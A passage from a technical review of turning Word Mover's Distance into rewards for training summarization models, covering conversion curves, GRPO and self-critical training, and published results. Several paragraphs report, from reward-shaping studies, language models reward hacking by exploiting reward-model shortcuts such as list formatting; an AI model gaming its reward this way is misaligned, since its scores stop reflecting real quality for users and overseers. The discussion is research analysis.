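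Good texts can also get low scores from exp(-W). Clark and colleagues compared a human-written summary with the opening of the news story it condensed and got a WMS of 0.058. A reader who expects good texts to score near 1 would think the summary was bad. How much the flat curve slows learning depends on the training algorithm, because some algorithms rescale rewards before using them.

### Choosing a and b

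Jangra and colleagues say only that they set a = 1 and b = 0.5 "after extensive experimentations". They don't publish results for other values, so it is unclear whether this setting was much better than nearby ones or whether a wide range would have worked equally well. The choice also depends on their embeddings and on comparing single sentences, so someone who scores whole summaries would have to choose new values.

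One way to choose is to put the half-height point at the distance where the model starts. This is a suggestion based on the shape of the curve, and none of the studies here has tested it for WMD:

1. Before reinforcement learning begins, sample summaries from the model for a few hundred training articles and compute their distances to the references.
2. Take the median distance, m.
3. Pick a value of a for the shape of the curve, then set b = ln(a + 2)/m.

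A typical summary then scores 0.5 at the start, and its score can rise or fall from there. The table shows the effect of different values of a under this rule. The scores don't depend on the median, but b does, and the values of b shown are for a median of 4.34.

| a | b | Score at half the median distance | Score at the median | Score at 1.5 times the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
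| 1 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Once the half-height point is fixed, changing a from 0 to 1 makes little difference. Most of the difference between exp(-W) and Jangra and colleagues' setting therefore comes from the smaller b, and a plain exponential with a suitable b would have given nearly the same similarities.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* offers some indirect support for putting the steep part of the curve near the starting point. It compares several S-shaped conversions of a reward model's scores. Centred versions, which are steepest around the scores the model being trained earns at the start, consistently won more comparisons than uncentred ones. A version that was steep only at higher scores did poorly early in training and led to reward hacking later. The paper concludes that a reward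 should grow quickly at first and then level off.

By that standard, exp(-W) has the wrong shape for summaries that start at a distance of 4.34, because it grows slowly at first and fastest just before a perfect match. An S-shaped curve with a = 10 would level off as summaries approach the reference. That seems sensible for summarization, where the reference is only one of many good summaries and matching its few remaining words has little value. However, the evidence comes from a different kind of reward, and WMD may behave differently.

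When a is very large, the curve is close to a hard threshold. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) points out two drawbacks of threshold rewards: a small change near the threshold can flip the reward, and many different responses earn exactly the same amount. A hard threshold is still the best choice in the paper's mathematical model, so the paper proposes a sigmoid that approaches one as its adjustable sharpness increases. For WMD, an a between 1 and 10 seems a reasonable starting point, since summaries on the same side of the median still get different scores.

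The same pair of parameters has to serve every article. If some references contain many unusual words and most summaries are far from them, those summaries will lie on the flat part of the curve. The whole spread of distances is therefore worth checking as well as the median, and worth measuring again after any change to the embeddings or the list of stop words.

### Other ways to convert a distance

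A simple alternative is 1/(1 + W), which has no parameters, gives 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 with a much longer tail than exp(-W). At a distance of 4.34 it gives 0.187. Reducing that distance by 0.1 raises the similarity by about 0.0036, which is more than twice the gain with exp(-W) but well below the gain with Jangra and colleagues' setting. Replacing W with bW would let users adapt the formula to their embeddings.

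For unit-length vectors, another option is 1 - W/2, which stays between 0 and 1. Reducing W by 0.1 always raises the score by 0.05. As a reward, this score ranks texts in the same order as negative distance and keeps the same relative gaps between them.

O' Neill and Bollegala (2019), in *Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation*, used WMD both to score image captions and as a reward for training a captioning model. They combined a WMD-based similarity, γ, with BLEU's penalty for short texts:

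$$s = \sigma(\text{BP} \cdot \gamma), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(e^{\,1-1/\ell},\, 1\right)$$

Here ℓ is the length of the generated caption divided by the length of the reference. BP is 1 for a caption at least as long as the reference and 0.37 for one half as long. They added the penalty to make the score easier to compare with BLEU, since WMD uses each word's share of the text and has no separate penalty for length.

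The sigmoid weakens this penalty. If γ is 1, a caption of full length scores 0.73 and one of half the length scores 0.59. Multiplying by BP after the sigmoid would have lowered the second score to 0.27. A caption with no measured similarity still scores 0.5, because that is the sigmoid of 0. O' Neill and Bollegala don't explain how they turn the distance into γ. It can't be just exp(-W), because they report average scores of up to 0.83, and exp(-W) is at most 1, which would keep s below 0.74.

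The same thing happens with another of their rewards, a model that rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. They use a sigmoid to map the rating to between 0 and 1, which turns a 0 into 0.5 and a 5 into 0.993. Dividing by 5 would have used the whole range. The generalized WMS formula avoids the problem because its numerator scales the sigmoid to equal exactly 1 at a distance of 0, and the similarity approaches 0 as the distance grows.

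### Conversions for cosine similarity

Many recent rewards turn each whole text into a single vector and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine never exceeds 1, but researchers still reshape it, for much the same reasons as with WMD.

Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, sets negative cosines to zero and raises the rest to a power:

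$$r = \max(0, \cos)^{\alpha}$$

Raising the cosine to the power α = 4 turns 0.9 into 0.66, 0.7 into 0.24 and 0.5 into 0.06. Like exp(-W), this widens the gaps between good outputs and puts the poor ones close together near zero. Plashchinsky trained two sizes of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to match a stronger model's outputs on five tasks, such as naming antonyms and copying sentences. The average reward rose on all five, while a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else stayed close to zero.

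This is good evidence that partial credit helps a weak model get started. It doesn't show that the power helps, because α was 4 in every run. The power also makes the reported rewards lower than the similarities they are computed from. On a task of rewriting happy sentences as sad ones, the average reward levelled off at around 0.4, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues use a threshold in their work on Tibetan. Similarities up to a level τ earn nothing, and the rest of the range is stretched to run from 0 to 1:

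$$R_{\text{similarity}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \cos \le \tau \\[1ex] \dfrac{\cos - \tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } \cos > \tau \end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues set τ at a minimum level of quality that the model reached after a short round of likelihood training. After that round, the model's average cosine on translation was 0.56. If τ were 0.56, a translation with a cosine of 0.72 would earn 0.36, and one at 0.55 would earn the same as gibberish. They wanted the threshold to keep noise from bad outputs out of the training, but it also means the model learns nothing from the difference between a bad output and a slightly better one. They compared different combinations of rewards but did not report a run without the threshold.

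Wang and colleagues ran that comparison on a model that repairs faulty software. The reward was the similarity between the model's repair and a human programmer's. They measured it lexically, by comparing the text of the two repairs, or semantically, with a score from a large language model. In half of the runs, they set every reward below 0.5 to zero. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over four attempts, first when the model received the files that needed fixing and then when it received files from an automatic search.

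| Reward | Rewards below 0.5 | Solved, correct files | Solved, files from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Lexical similarity | Kept | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Lexical similarity | Set to zero | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Semantic similarity | Kept | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Semantic similarity | Set to zero | 42.9% | 42.1% |

The threshold helped a little with lexical similarity but not with semantic similarity. Wang and colleagues attribute this to low lexical scores being unreliable, while low semantic scores still carry useful information. That is plausible, since two repairs can look different and both work. But the threshold changed these averages by only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, and a single problem in the 500-problem test set is worth 0.2 points. For semantic similarity, the effect on the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts was also mixed.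 The threshold lowered that share from 58.6% to 57.0% with the correct files and raised it from 56.4% to 56.8% with the files from the search.

It is unclear which of the two results would apply to WMS, because WMS measures closeness of meaning but ranks summaries similarly to word matching. Either way, a threshold would have to suit the conversion. A cut-off of 0.5 on exp(-W) would remove the reward from every summary more than 0.69 away from its reference, including the human-written one that scored 0.058. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the same cut-off would fall at a distance of 2.2, and the average summary at the start of training in Clark and colleagues' experiment would still receive no reward.

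## Using the similarity as the reward in training

The three training loops below all sample an output, score it against the reference and subtract a baseline from the score. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces the output. The loops differ in what the model samples and where the baseline comes from.

### Self-critical training

Clark and colleagues used a version of REINFORCE that Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, had developed for describing pictures. The baseline is the score of the model's own best guess. For each article, the loop has four steps:

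1. Sample a summary ŷ, drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities.
2. Write a second summary ỹ greedily, taking the most probable word every time.
3. Compute the similarity of each summary to the reference, which gives the rewards r(ŷ) and r(ỹ).
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss

$$L_{RL} = \big(r(\tilde{y}) - r(\hat{y})\big) \sum_{t} \log p(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{t-1}, d)$$

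where d is the article. The bracket is the baseline minus the reward because training minimizes this loss, so a sample that beats the baseline becomes more probable, as in any REINFORCE update. Every word in the sample gets the same weight, so a good summary with one clumsy phrase reinforces the phrase as well.

This baseline needs one extra generation pass and no extra network. In a comparison by Rennie and colleagues, likelihood training scored 90.9 on CIDEr, a captioning score based on shared word sequences. Ranzato and colleagues' method scored 104.9 and self-critical training 106.3, so most of the gain came from training on the score, which both methods do. Rennie and colleagues also found they could train on whole captions straight after likelihood training, without extending the part trained on the score a few words at a time.

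Clark and colleagues started from a model that had finished likelihood training and then combined the two losses:

$$L_{MIXED} = \gamma L_{RL} + (1-\gamma) L_{MLE}$$

Here $L_{MLE}$ is the likelihood loss, included to keep the text readable. The weight γ started at 0.97 and rose gradually. They used a hundredth of the first stage's learning rate and kept the model version with the highest reward on a sample of validation articles.

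The final summaries were generated with beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial summaries at each step. The greedy baseline therefore only approximates how the finished model generates summaries. Rennie and colleagues proposed using the same procedure for both the baseline and the final output.

### Rewarding only the choice of sentences

Jangra and colleagues adapted their system from a design in Chen and Bansal (2018), *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, which splits the work between two networks. An extractor picks a sentence from the article, and a paraphraser, which the reward doesn't train, rewrites it as a sentence of the summary.

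Both networks first need ordinary training. For each reference sentence, Jangra and colleagues find the article sentence with the smallest Word Mover's Distance (WMD) to it. The extractor learns to pick that article sentence, and the paraphraser learns to turn it into the reference sentence. Chen and Bansal explain that reinforcement learning can't start from scratch here because an untrained extractor picks irrelevant sentences, and an untrained paraphraser makes the reward mostly noise even when the extractor picks well.

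Reinforcement learning then trains the extractor:

1. The extractor reads all the article's sentences, gives each a probability and samples one.
2. The paraphraser, whose parameters stay fixed, rewrites it.
3. The program computes the similarity between the rewritten sentence and the reference sentence in the same position. This is the reward for the step.
4. A third network, the critic, predicts the total reward still to come from the current state. The advantage is the total that actually follows minus this prediction.
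5. The extractor makes choices with a positive advantage more probable, and the critic reduces the squared error of its prediction.

The method is actor-critic training, with the extractor as the actor. The extractor has far fewer possible outputs to search than a model that writes word by word. An article of 780 tokens has about 26 sentences, so there are about 360,000 ways to choose and order four of them. With the 30,000-word vocabulary that Clark and colleagues used, there are about $10^{250}$ possible 56-word summaries.

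Chen and Bansal kept the paraphraser fixed because they expected a reward on individual words to raise the score but make the text less fluent. In preliminary experiments they also trained the paraphraser by reinforcement learning, but the overall ROUGE score didn't improve. They suspected that rewarding each sentence separately had led to repetition between sentences. Because the paraphraser is fixed, the reward can't correct its mistakes. If it misstates a fact, the extractor can only learn to choose a different sentence.

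The extractor also has to decide how many sentences to pick. Chen and Bansal added a "stop" option, which earns the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary, and gave no reward for picks beyond the number of sentences in the reference. Jangra and colleagues say they kept the remaining details of Chen and Bansal's implementation, which would include this rule.

### Comparing summaries within a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training a language model on mathematics. GRPO is a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that saves memory by removing the critic, which PPO trains alongside the model. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models.

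For each article, the model samples a group of G summaries, and the program scores them all against the same reference. The advantage of summary i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Each word in the summary receives this advantage, and training raises or lowers the word's probability accordingly.

The program usually updates the model several times on each batch of samples, so the model drifts from the version that generated them. GRPO therefore multiplies the advantage by the ratio of each word's new probability to its old one. A word no longer affects the update once this ratio has risen past a limit, often 20% above 1, if the advantage is positive, or fallen past a similar limit below 1 if it is negative. Some implementations also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, but many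 don't.

The formula does not require a mathematical answer. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, used GRPO to train models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to write long answers. They sampled answers in groups of four and tried ROUGE-L and BERTScore, computed against a reference answer, as rewards. Word Mover Similarity (WMS) could replace either one with no other change to the training loop.

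### Adding a constant to the reward

Adding the same amount to every reward makes no difference in self-critical training or GRPO. In self-critical training, the amount is in both r(ỹ) and r(ŷ), so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In GRPO, it raises the mean by as much as it raises each reward, so the difference between them stays the same.

More generally, Rennie and colleagues show that any baseline b that doesn't depend on the sampled text leaves the average update unchanged:

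$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log p(y)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla p(y) = b\,\nabla \sum_y p(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

A good baseline reduces the randomness of individual updates but doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1 and the gradient of their sum is therefore zero.

So a high minimum score, such as the 0.538 that Jangra and colleagues' conversion would give with unit-length vectors, does no harm by itself, but it leaves the scores closer together, which can matter.

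The sentence extractor is an exception, because the number of rewards it collects depends on when it stops. If each pick earned the negative distance, every pick would lower the total, and the extractor could do better by stopping at once. If each pick within the reference's length earned an extra 0.5, stopping early would forfeit more reward. With a similarity that is never negative, no pick lowers the total, but the size of its values still affects how long the summaries are.

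### How the scale changes the balance of a mixed loss

Multiplying all the rewards by 10 makes the reward term in the mixed loss ten times larger but does not change the likelihood term. The small values of exp(-W), where W is the WMD, therefore weaken the reward term relative to the likelihood term.

Suppose the greedy summary has a distance of 4.34, about where Clark and colleagues' model started, and the sampled summary has a distance of 3.84. The table shows the weight that the mixed loss puts on the log-probability of each word when γ is 0.97.

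| Conversion | Difference in reward | Weight on each sampled word | Weight on each reference word |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(-W) | 0.0085 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.03 |

Even with γ at 0.97, the likelihood term has more than three times the weight of the reward term in this example when the reward is exp(-W). γ would have to exceed 0.99 for the two weights to be equal. The actual effect of each term also depends on how probable the words already are.

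Clark and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients. The scale of the whole loss therefore has little effect on the updates, but the relative sizes of its parts still matter. Clark and colleagues multiply the similarity by a constant in their tables. Doing the same in training would restore the balance between the parts, but they don't mention doing so.

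The scale also complicates comparisons between rewards. Clark and colleagues trained one model each with ROUGE-L, WMS, Sentence Mover's Similarity (SMS) and the combined S+WMS, and changed nothing else. But these scores have very different ranges. Between their machine-written summaries about the Baltimore police and the chocolate bars, ROUGE-L differs by 0.221, SMS by 0.078, S+WMS by 0.036 and WMS by 0.016. Unless they rescaled the rewards, the same γ gave ROUGE-L much more influence than WMS. Differences between the models may then partly reflect how strongly each reward influenced training, as well as what it measured.

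GRPO removes this problem when the similarity is the only reward, because it divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the rewards. If the program sums several rewards before computing the advantage, their relative scales still matter.

### How the curve distributes the advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation does not make the conversion from distance to similarity linear. Suppose a group has four summaries at distances of 2, 3, 4 and 7 from the reference.

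| Distance W | exp(-W) | Advantage | a = 1, b = 0.5 | Advantage | Advantage with -W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.135 | 1.63 | 0.538 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.050 | -0.03 | 0.365 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.018 | -0.63 | 0.238 | -0.35 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.001 | -0.97 | 0.059 | -1.38 | -1.60 |

These figures use the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it, dividing the sum of the squared differences by the group size. Software that divides by one less than the group size would give advantages that are all 13% smaller.

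All three conversions rank the summaries in the same order, but they affect training differently. Using exp(-W) reinforces only the best summary. It slightly discourages the second-best, and it scores the summary at distance 7 only a little lower than the one at 4, although it is much further away. The plain negative distance reinforces the second-best summary half as much as the best, and its strongest push is away from the worst. Jangra and colleagues' setting falls between these two.

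The parameter b therefore still affects the advantages in GRPO, even though the scale of the rewards doesn't. As b approaches 0, the curve straightens over the range of the group's distances, and the advantages approach those we would get by using the negative distance as the reward. With a very large b, the best of the four would get an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others -0.58, however far apart their distances were.

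For exp(-W), GRPO also solves the problem of the flat tail. If all four distances were larger by 5, every similarity would be multiplied by the same factor, about 0.007. The standard deviation would shrink by that factor too, so the advantages would not change. An article whose summaries are all far from the reference therefore counts as much as one whose summaries are close.

The implementation in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which can shrink the advantages when the standard deviation is also small. For distances W of 7, 8, 9 and 12, the standard deviation of exp(-W) is 0.00035, so a constant of 0.0001 would reduce the advantages by 22%.

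Dividing by the standard deviation also has a drawback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it increases the advantages when the rewards in a group vary little. Four near-identical summaries at distances of 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.05 would get advantages of about 1.1, 0.5, 0 and -1.6, much as if the distances were whole units apart. A difference of 0.01 may come from a single synonym, so training would put a lot of weight on chance differences in wording.

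*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* also tests Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division. Near-identical summaries then have little effect on training, but all the summaries of an article also have little effect if their W values are so large that exp(-W) is nearly flat. A smaller b is safer with this variant.

### Committing to one reference or hedging between several

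An article usually has more than one good summary, and the model can't know which one the reference will be. Suppose an article reports that a factory burned down. One editor would write about the lost jobs and another about the cause of the fire, and each is equally likely to have written the reference. A summary about the jobs has a distance of 1 from the first editor's text and 5 from the second's. A summary that mixes the two has a distance of 3 from both.

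Both summaries have an average distance of 3, so they get the same average reward under the negative distance. Under exp(-W), committing to one reference gets a higher average reward, for the same reason that the model with distances of 1 and 5 had the higher average similarity earlier. Any convex curve, one that gets flatter as the distance grows, has the same effect. The table also shows how likely the chosen reference has to be before committing to it gets the higher average reward.

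| Conversion | Average reward for committing | Reward for hedging | Committing wins if its chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(-W) | 0.187 | 0.050 | 12% |
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 0.453 | 0.365 | 35% |
| -W | -3 | -3 | 50% |
| a = 10, b = 0.57 | 0.669 | 0.708 | 57% |

With exp(-W), writing about the jobs would be worthwhile even if seven out of eight editors preferred the cause. The last row uses an S-shaped curve, which bends the other way at short distances and so favours hedging here.

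The tie under the negative distance doesn't depend on convenient numbers. If a summary concatenates two possible references with the same number of words, half of its mass is already in place for either reference, and the other half must move from one reference to the other. Its WMD to each is therefore exactly half the distance between them.

GRPO preserves the preference for matching one editor over mixing the two. Suppose a group consists of one summary matching each editor and one mixture. With exp(-W) as the reward, the mixture gets an advantage of -0.57 whichever editor wrote the reference. Each of the other summaries gets 1.41 when its editor wrote the reference and -0.84 when the other editor did, averaging 0.28 over the two cases. With the negative distance as the reward, all three summaries average 0.

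Whether committing is desirable depends on how the model would otherwise hedge. A summary that reports both the lost jobs and the cause may serve a reader better than either editor's version. But a model can also hedge by choosing vague words that are moderately close to everything, or by running two statements together. In those cases a convex curve pushes it towards something a person might have written.

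### What happens when rewards level off

Two studies have examined how the shape of a reward affects training. Both concern learned reward models, so their findings may not apply to WMD.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the usual way of training a reward model. People choose between pairs of responses, and the model learns scores such that the probability of preferring one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. They then show that, for training with a penalty on moving away from the starting model, the right reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good:

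$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference response. Below this score, u rises almost linearly, and above it u soon levels off. Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a penalty weight of 1, training on the raw score multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about ten. The transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01, which seems closer to the difference a person would notice.

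A small language model was trained with PPO to be helpful and, separately, to be harmless. At every penalty strength, models trained with the transformed reward won more comparisons against the starting model than those trained with the raw reward. They also produced fewer outputs with very low or suspiciously high scores, and relied less on shortcuts that the reward models scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

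Subtracting $r_{\text{ref}}$ without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the argument about baselines. Using the log-sigmoid without the subtraction did worse than the raw reward. The reward therefore has to start levelling off at a score suited to each prompt. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set that score at the 85th percentile of the scores of the starting model's responses.

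*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu and colleagues) uses the sigmoid itself, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, so the reward is bounded below as well as above. The reference score $r_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a response by the starting model, and one such response per prompt was enough. After the models had trained with PPO for one pass through the data, another language model compared their responses with the starting model's. The length-adjusted win rates were 0.1% for the model trained on the raw reward, 47.6% for the one trained on the log-sigmoid and 70.8% for the one trained on the sigmoid.

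The log-sigmoid's poor result doesn't fit well with the earlier study. The two studies used different models, data and judges, so comparing them doesn't settle which transformation is better in general. The log-sigmoid may have done poorly because it has no lower bound, so very bad outputs can still produce extreme values.

The benefit also depended on the training algorithm. Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which distorts the advantages. In an actor-critic run with a 2-billion-parameter model, the final win rate was 0.40 with the raw reward and about 0.74 with the sigmoid. The effect was smaller and less consistent with GRPO, which has no critic. The sigmoid finished ahead with one model, at 0.62 against 0.52, and slightly behind with another, at 0.81 against 0.84. Even with PPO, shaping mainly prevented a later decline and did little to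 raise the best win rate reached during training.

Of the three loops, this argument for bounded rewards applies most directly to the sentence extractor, because that loop trains a critic. WMS is already bounded. A WMS of 1, the maximum, also always means that the summary has the same words as the reference in the same proportions, whereas Fu and colleagues found that their learned reward model's preferences stopped tracking the judge's once they rose above about 0.8.

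The argument about diminishing returns is harder to apply. If WMS is read as the probability that a summary is good, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues' reasoning says to reward its logarithm. For exp(-W), that is just the negative distance. For the generalized formula with a above 0, it is

$$\log r = \log \sigma(\ln a - bW) + \text{constant}$$

which is their transformation with -bW as the score and -ln a as the reference score. Using this logarithm would remove the convex curve's preference for committing to one reference and put more weight on improving poor summaries. It would also remove the floor that Fu and colleagues recommend. Neither study tested it with WMD, and reading a similarity as a probability is itself a large assumption.

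A simpler option is to borrow the separate centre for each prompt. Self-critical training could subtract the sample's distance from the greedy summary's distance and use the sigmoid of the result as the reward. The greedy summary would always score 0.5, and a sample 0.5 closer to the reference would score 0.62, whether the article was easy or hard. With exp(-W), the same improvement raises the reward by 0.24 when the greedy summary is at a distance of 1, but by only 0.0085 when it is at 4.34.

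## What models trained on the reward wrote

Clark and colleagues ran the fullest test of Word Mover Similarity (WMS) as a reward. They trained one summarization model with four different rewards and asked people to compare the summaries. Jangra and colleagues changed the reward for a sentence extractor, and O'Neill and Bollegala changed it for an image captioning model. All three studies found gains on some scores, but some of those scores had also served as rewards.

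### One summarizer, four rewards

Clark and colleagues trained a model that is tiny by current standards. A two-layer recurrent network reads the article, and another writes the summary and can copy words from the article. After likelihood training, they continued training with ROUGE-L, WMS, Sentence Mover's Similarity (SMS) or the combined S+WMS as the reward. Each run used the same network, settings and starting point. The table gives average scores on the test articles, with ROUGE multiplied by 100 and the other scores by 1,000.

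| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | WMS | SMS | S+WMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood training only) | 36.95 | 15.56 | 34.00 | 13.02 | 90.05 | 32.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.46 | 16.10 | 34.39 | 13.07 | 86.48 | 31.87 |
| WMS | 38.17 | 16.52 | 34.97 | 14.52 | 95.68 | 34.77 |
| SMS | 38.52 | 16.52 | 35.33 | 15.15 | 96.65 | 35.50 |
| S+WMS | 37.20 | 15.67 | 34.15 | 13.32 | 91.09 | 32.64 |

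The WMS and SMS models beat the ROUGE-L model on every score, even ROUGE-L. The SMS model was best or tied for best in every column. The S+WMS model hardly changed during training and scored lower than the ROUGE-L model on all three ROUGE scores.

Only the model trained on SMS scored highest on its own reward, which is odd, because a model trained on a score ought to do well on it. WMS and S+WMS rank summaries almost identically, yet training on WMS raised the S+WMS score by 2.62, while training on S+WMS raised it by only 0.49. It's hard to see how the content of the rewards could explain that difference. More likely, some training runs went better than others. Clark and colleagues report one result per reward, so we can't tell how much a second run would have differed.

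The ROUGE-L run in particular looks weak. Clark and colleagues list an earlier model of similar design that was trained with ROUGE-L as the reward and scored 35.49 on ROUGE-L, slightly above their SMS model. They note that earlier models were probably tuned more heavily and used more complex networks. That is a fair reason to retrain the baseline, but it means the mover rewards beat a weak version of ROUGE-L training.

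The gains are also small when measured as distance. A rise in WMS from 13.02 to 14.52 corresponds to a typical summary's distance from its reference falling from about 4.34 to 4.23.

### What the judges preferred

Clark and colleagues then recruited crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk as judges. For each of 100 articles, three judges chose between the ROUGE-L model's summary and one from another model. The table gives votes for the other model first, then votes for the ROUGE-L model. The rest of the 300 votes in each comparison were ties.

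| Question | WMS model | SMS model | S+WMS model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer repeated ideas | 122 to 76 | 144 to 64 | 132 to 66 |
| Clearer ideas | 158 to 102 | 170 to 83 | 166 to 83 |
| Fewer superfluous details | 161 to 99 | 174 to 79 | 166 to 84 |
| Better overall | 160 to 108 | 179 to 85 | 179 to 84 |

Leaving out ties, the WMS model won 60% of the overall votes and the other two each won 68%. The S+WMS result is the most surprising because judges preferred that model's summaries by two to one, even though its ROUGE scores were lower than the ROUGE-L model's.

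Clark and colleagues report that every difference is significant at p < 0.001. But three people who read the same two summaries will tend to agree, so 300 votes provide less evidence than 300 independent opinions would. If all three always agreed, there would be only 100 independent opinions. In a simple sign test, the probability of so large an overall lead arising by chance would then be about 7% for the WMS model and still below 0.1% for the SMS model. The evidence of a preference is therefore strong for the SMS model and somewhat weaker for the WMS model.

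A bigger problem is that the judges never saw summaries from likelihood training alone. Their votes could mean that the mover rewards improved the summaries or that the ROUGE-L reward made them worse. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because the S+WMS model has nearly the same automatic scores as the starting model. Its large win may mostly reflect a decline in the ROUGE-L model's summaries. ROUGE-L training also lowered the SMS score from 90.05 to 86.48.

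The judges saw neither the article nor the reference. They could still notice repetition or a muddled sentence, but they had no way to answer the overall question, which was whether the summary communicates the article's content effectively.

One published example shows what the judges could miss. The story is about a contest that Priscilla Presley, Elvis's former wife, ran with a television show, in which the winning couple would marry in a new Elvis chapel in Las Vegas. In the SMS model's summary, "priscilla presley will tie the knot" there, while the ROUGE-L and S+WMS summaries correctly described her as a witness. A judge who saw only the summaries would find nothing wrong with the false sentence, but could mark down the ROUGE-L summary for ending with an irrelevant count of Elvis's sold-out shows.

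Clark and colleagues blame the error on the lack of word-level scoring in SMS and suggest that better sentence embeddings might help. The WMS model avoided the error and wrote two sentences very close to those in the reference. They don't name the "69-year-old" who launched the contest, but neither does the reference.

### One mixing weight for four rewards

Unless Clark and colleagues rescaled the rewards, using the same mixing weight γ for all of them gives ROUGE-L more influence relative to the likelihood term than WMS, because ROUGE-L values are larger. A model trained on ROUGE-L scaled down to match WMS would control for this, but the paper doesn't include one.

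The difference in scale between the rewards could explain part of the human preference. The likelihood term keeps the text readable, and a reward with large values outweighs it. The ROUGE-L model may have lost some fluency this way, while the WMS reward was too small to do much harm.

But scale can't explain all of the results. The average values, from largest to smallest, are ROUGE-L, SMS, S+WMS and WMS, and the gains don't follow that order or its reverse. If training had pushed the model strongly towards ROUGE-L, ROUGE-L should also have risen by more than 0.39.

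An easy fix is to divide each reward by its standard deviation over summaries from the starting model, so that all the rewards have about the same influence on training at first. A more thorough fix is to try several values of γ for each reward and choose between them with a measure that isn't used in any of the rewards. One run took Clark and colleagues one to two days on a single graphics processor, so five values for each of four rewards would take 20 to 40 days of processor time.

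### A new reward for a sentence extractor

Jangra and colleagues avoid the mixing weight because their reward trains only the choice of sentences. They used two extractors. The first is Chen and Bansal's, which initially learns from article sentences chosen by ROUGE-L. The second is their own version, which initially learns from sentences chosen by Word Mover's Distance (WMD). They trained each extractor separately with ROUGE-L and with generalized WMS as the reward, so the effect of the reward can be separated from the effect of the change in initial training.

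| First learned from sentences chosen by | Reward | ROUGE-L | METEOR | WMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | ROUGE-L | 38.53 | 20.38 | 13.70 |
| ROUGE-L | Generalized WMS | 38.45 | 21.47 | 14.42 |
| WMD | ROUGE-L | 38.89 | 20.52 | 14.56 |
| WMD | Generalized WMS | 38.81 | 21.34 | 14.60 |

METEOR is a score that matches single words, including by stem or synonym, and weights recall more heavily than precision.

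In the older system, the new reward raised WMS by 0.72 and left ROUGE-L almost unchanged. In the newer system, it raised WMS by only 0.04. Changing the sentences that the extractor first learns from, while keeping the ROUGE-L reward, raised WMS by 0.86. Better examples in ordinary training could therefore provide most of the new reward's gain without reinforcement learning on WMS.

The METEOR gains of 1.09 and 0.82 are more interesting, because neither reward uses METEOR. But METEOR emphasizes recall, which can raise the score of a longer summary because it tends to contain more of the reference's words. Extractors that copy four whole sentences score 21.86 and 22.81, higher than any of the reinforced systems. Jangra and colleagues don't report the lengths of the summaries, so the gains may come from better choices of sentences or only from longer summaries.

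Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the ROUGE-L of the paper's own system from 37.21 to 38.81 and its WMS from 13.81 to 14.60. The later system also added a beam search that avoids repeated phrases, so the gains can't all be attributed to the reward.

Choosing better sentences could raise the scores far more than switching between the two rewards did. When the program used the references to pick the closest article sentences and gave these to the same paraphraser, WMS rose to 20.14 and ROUGE-L to 47.34, but no real system can look at the references.

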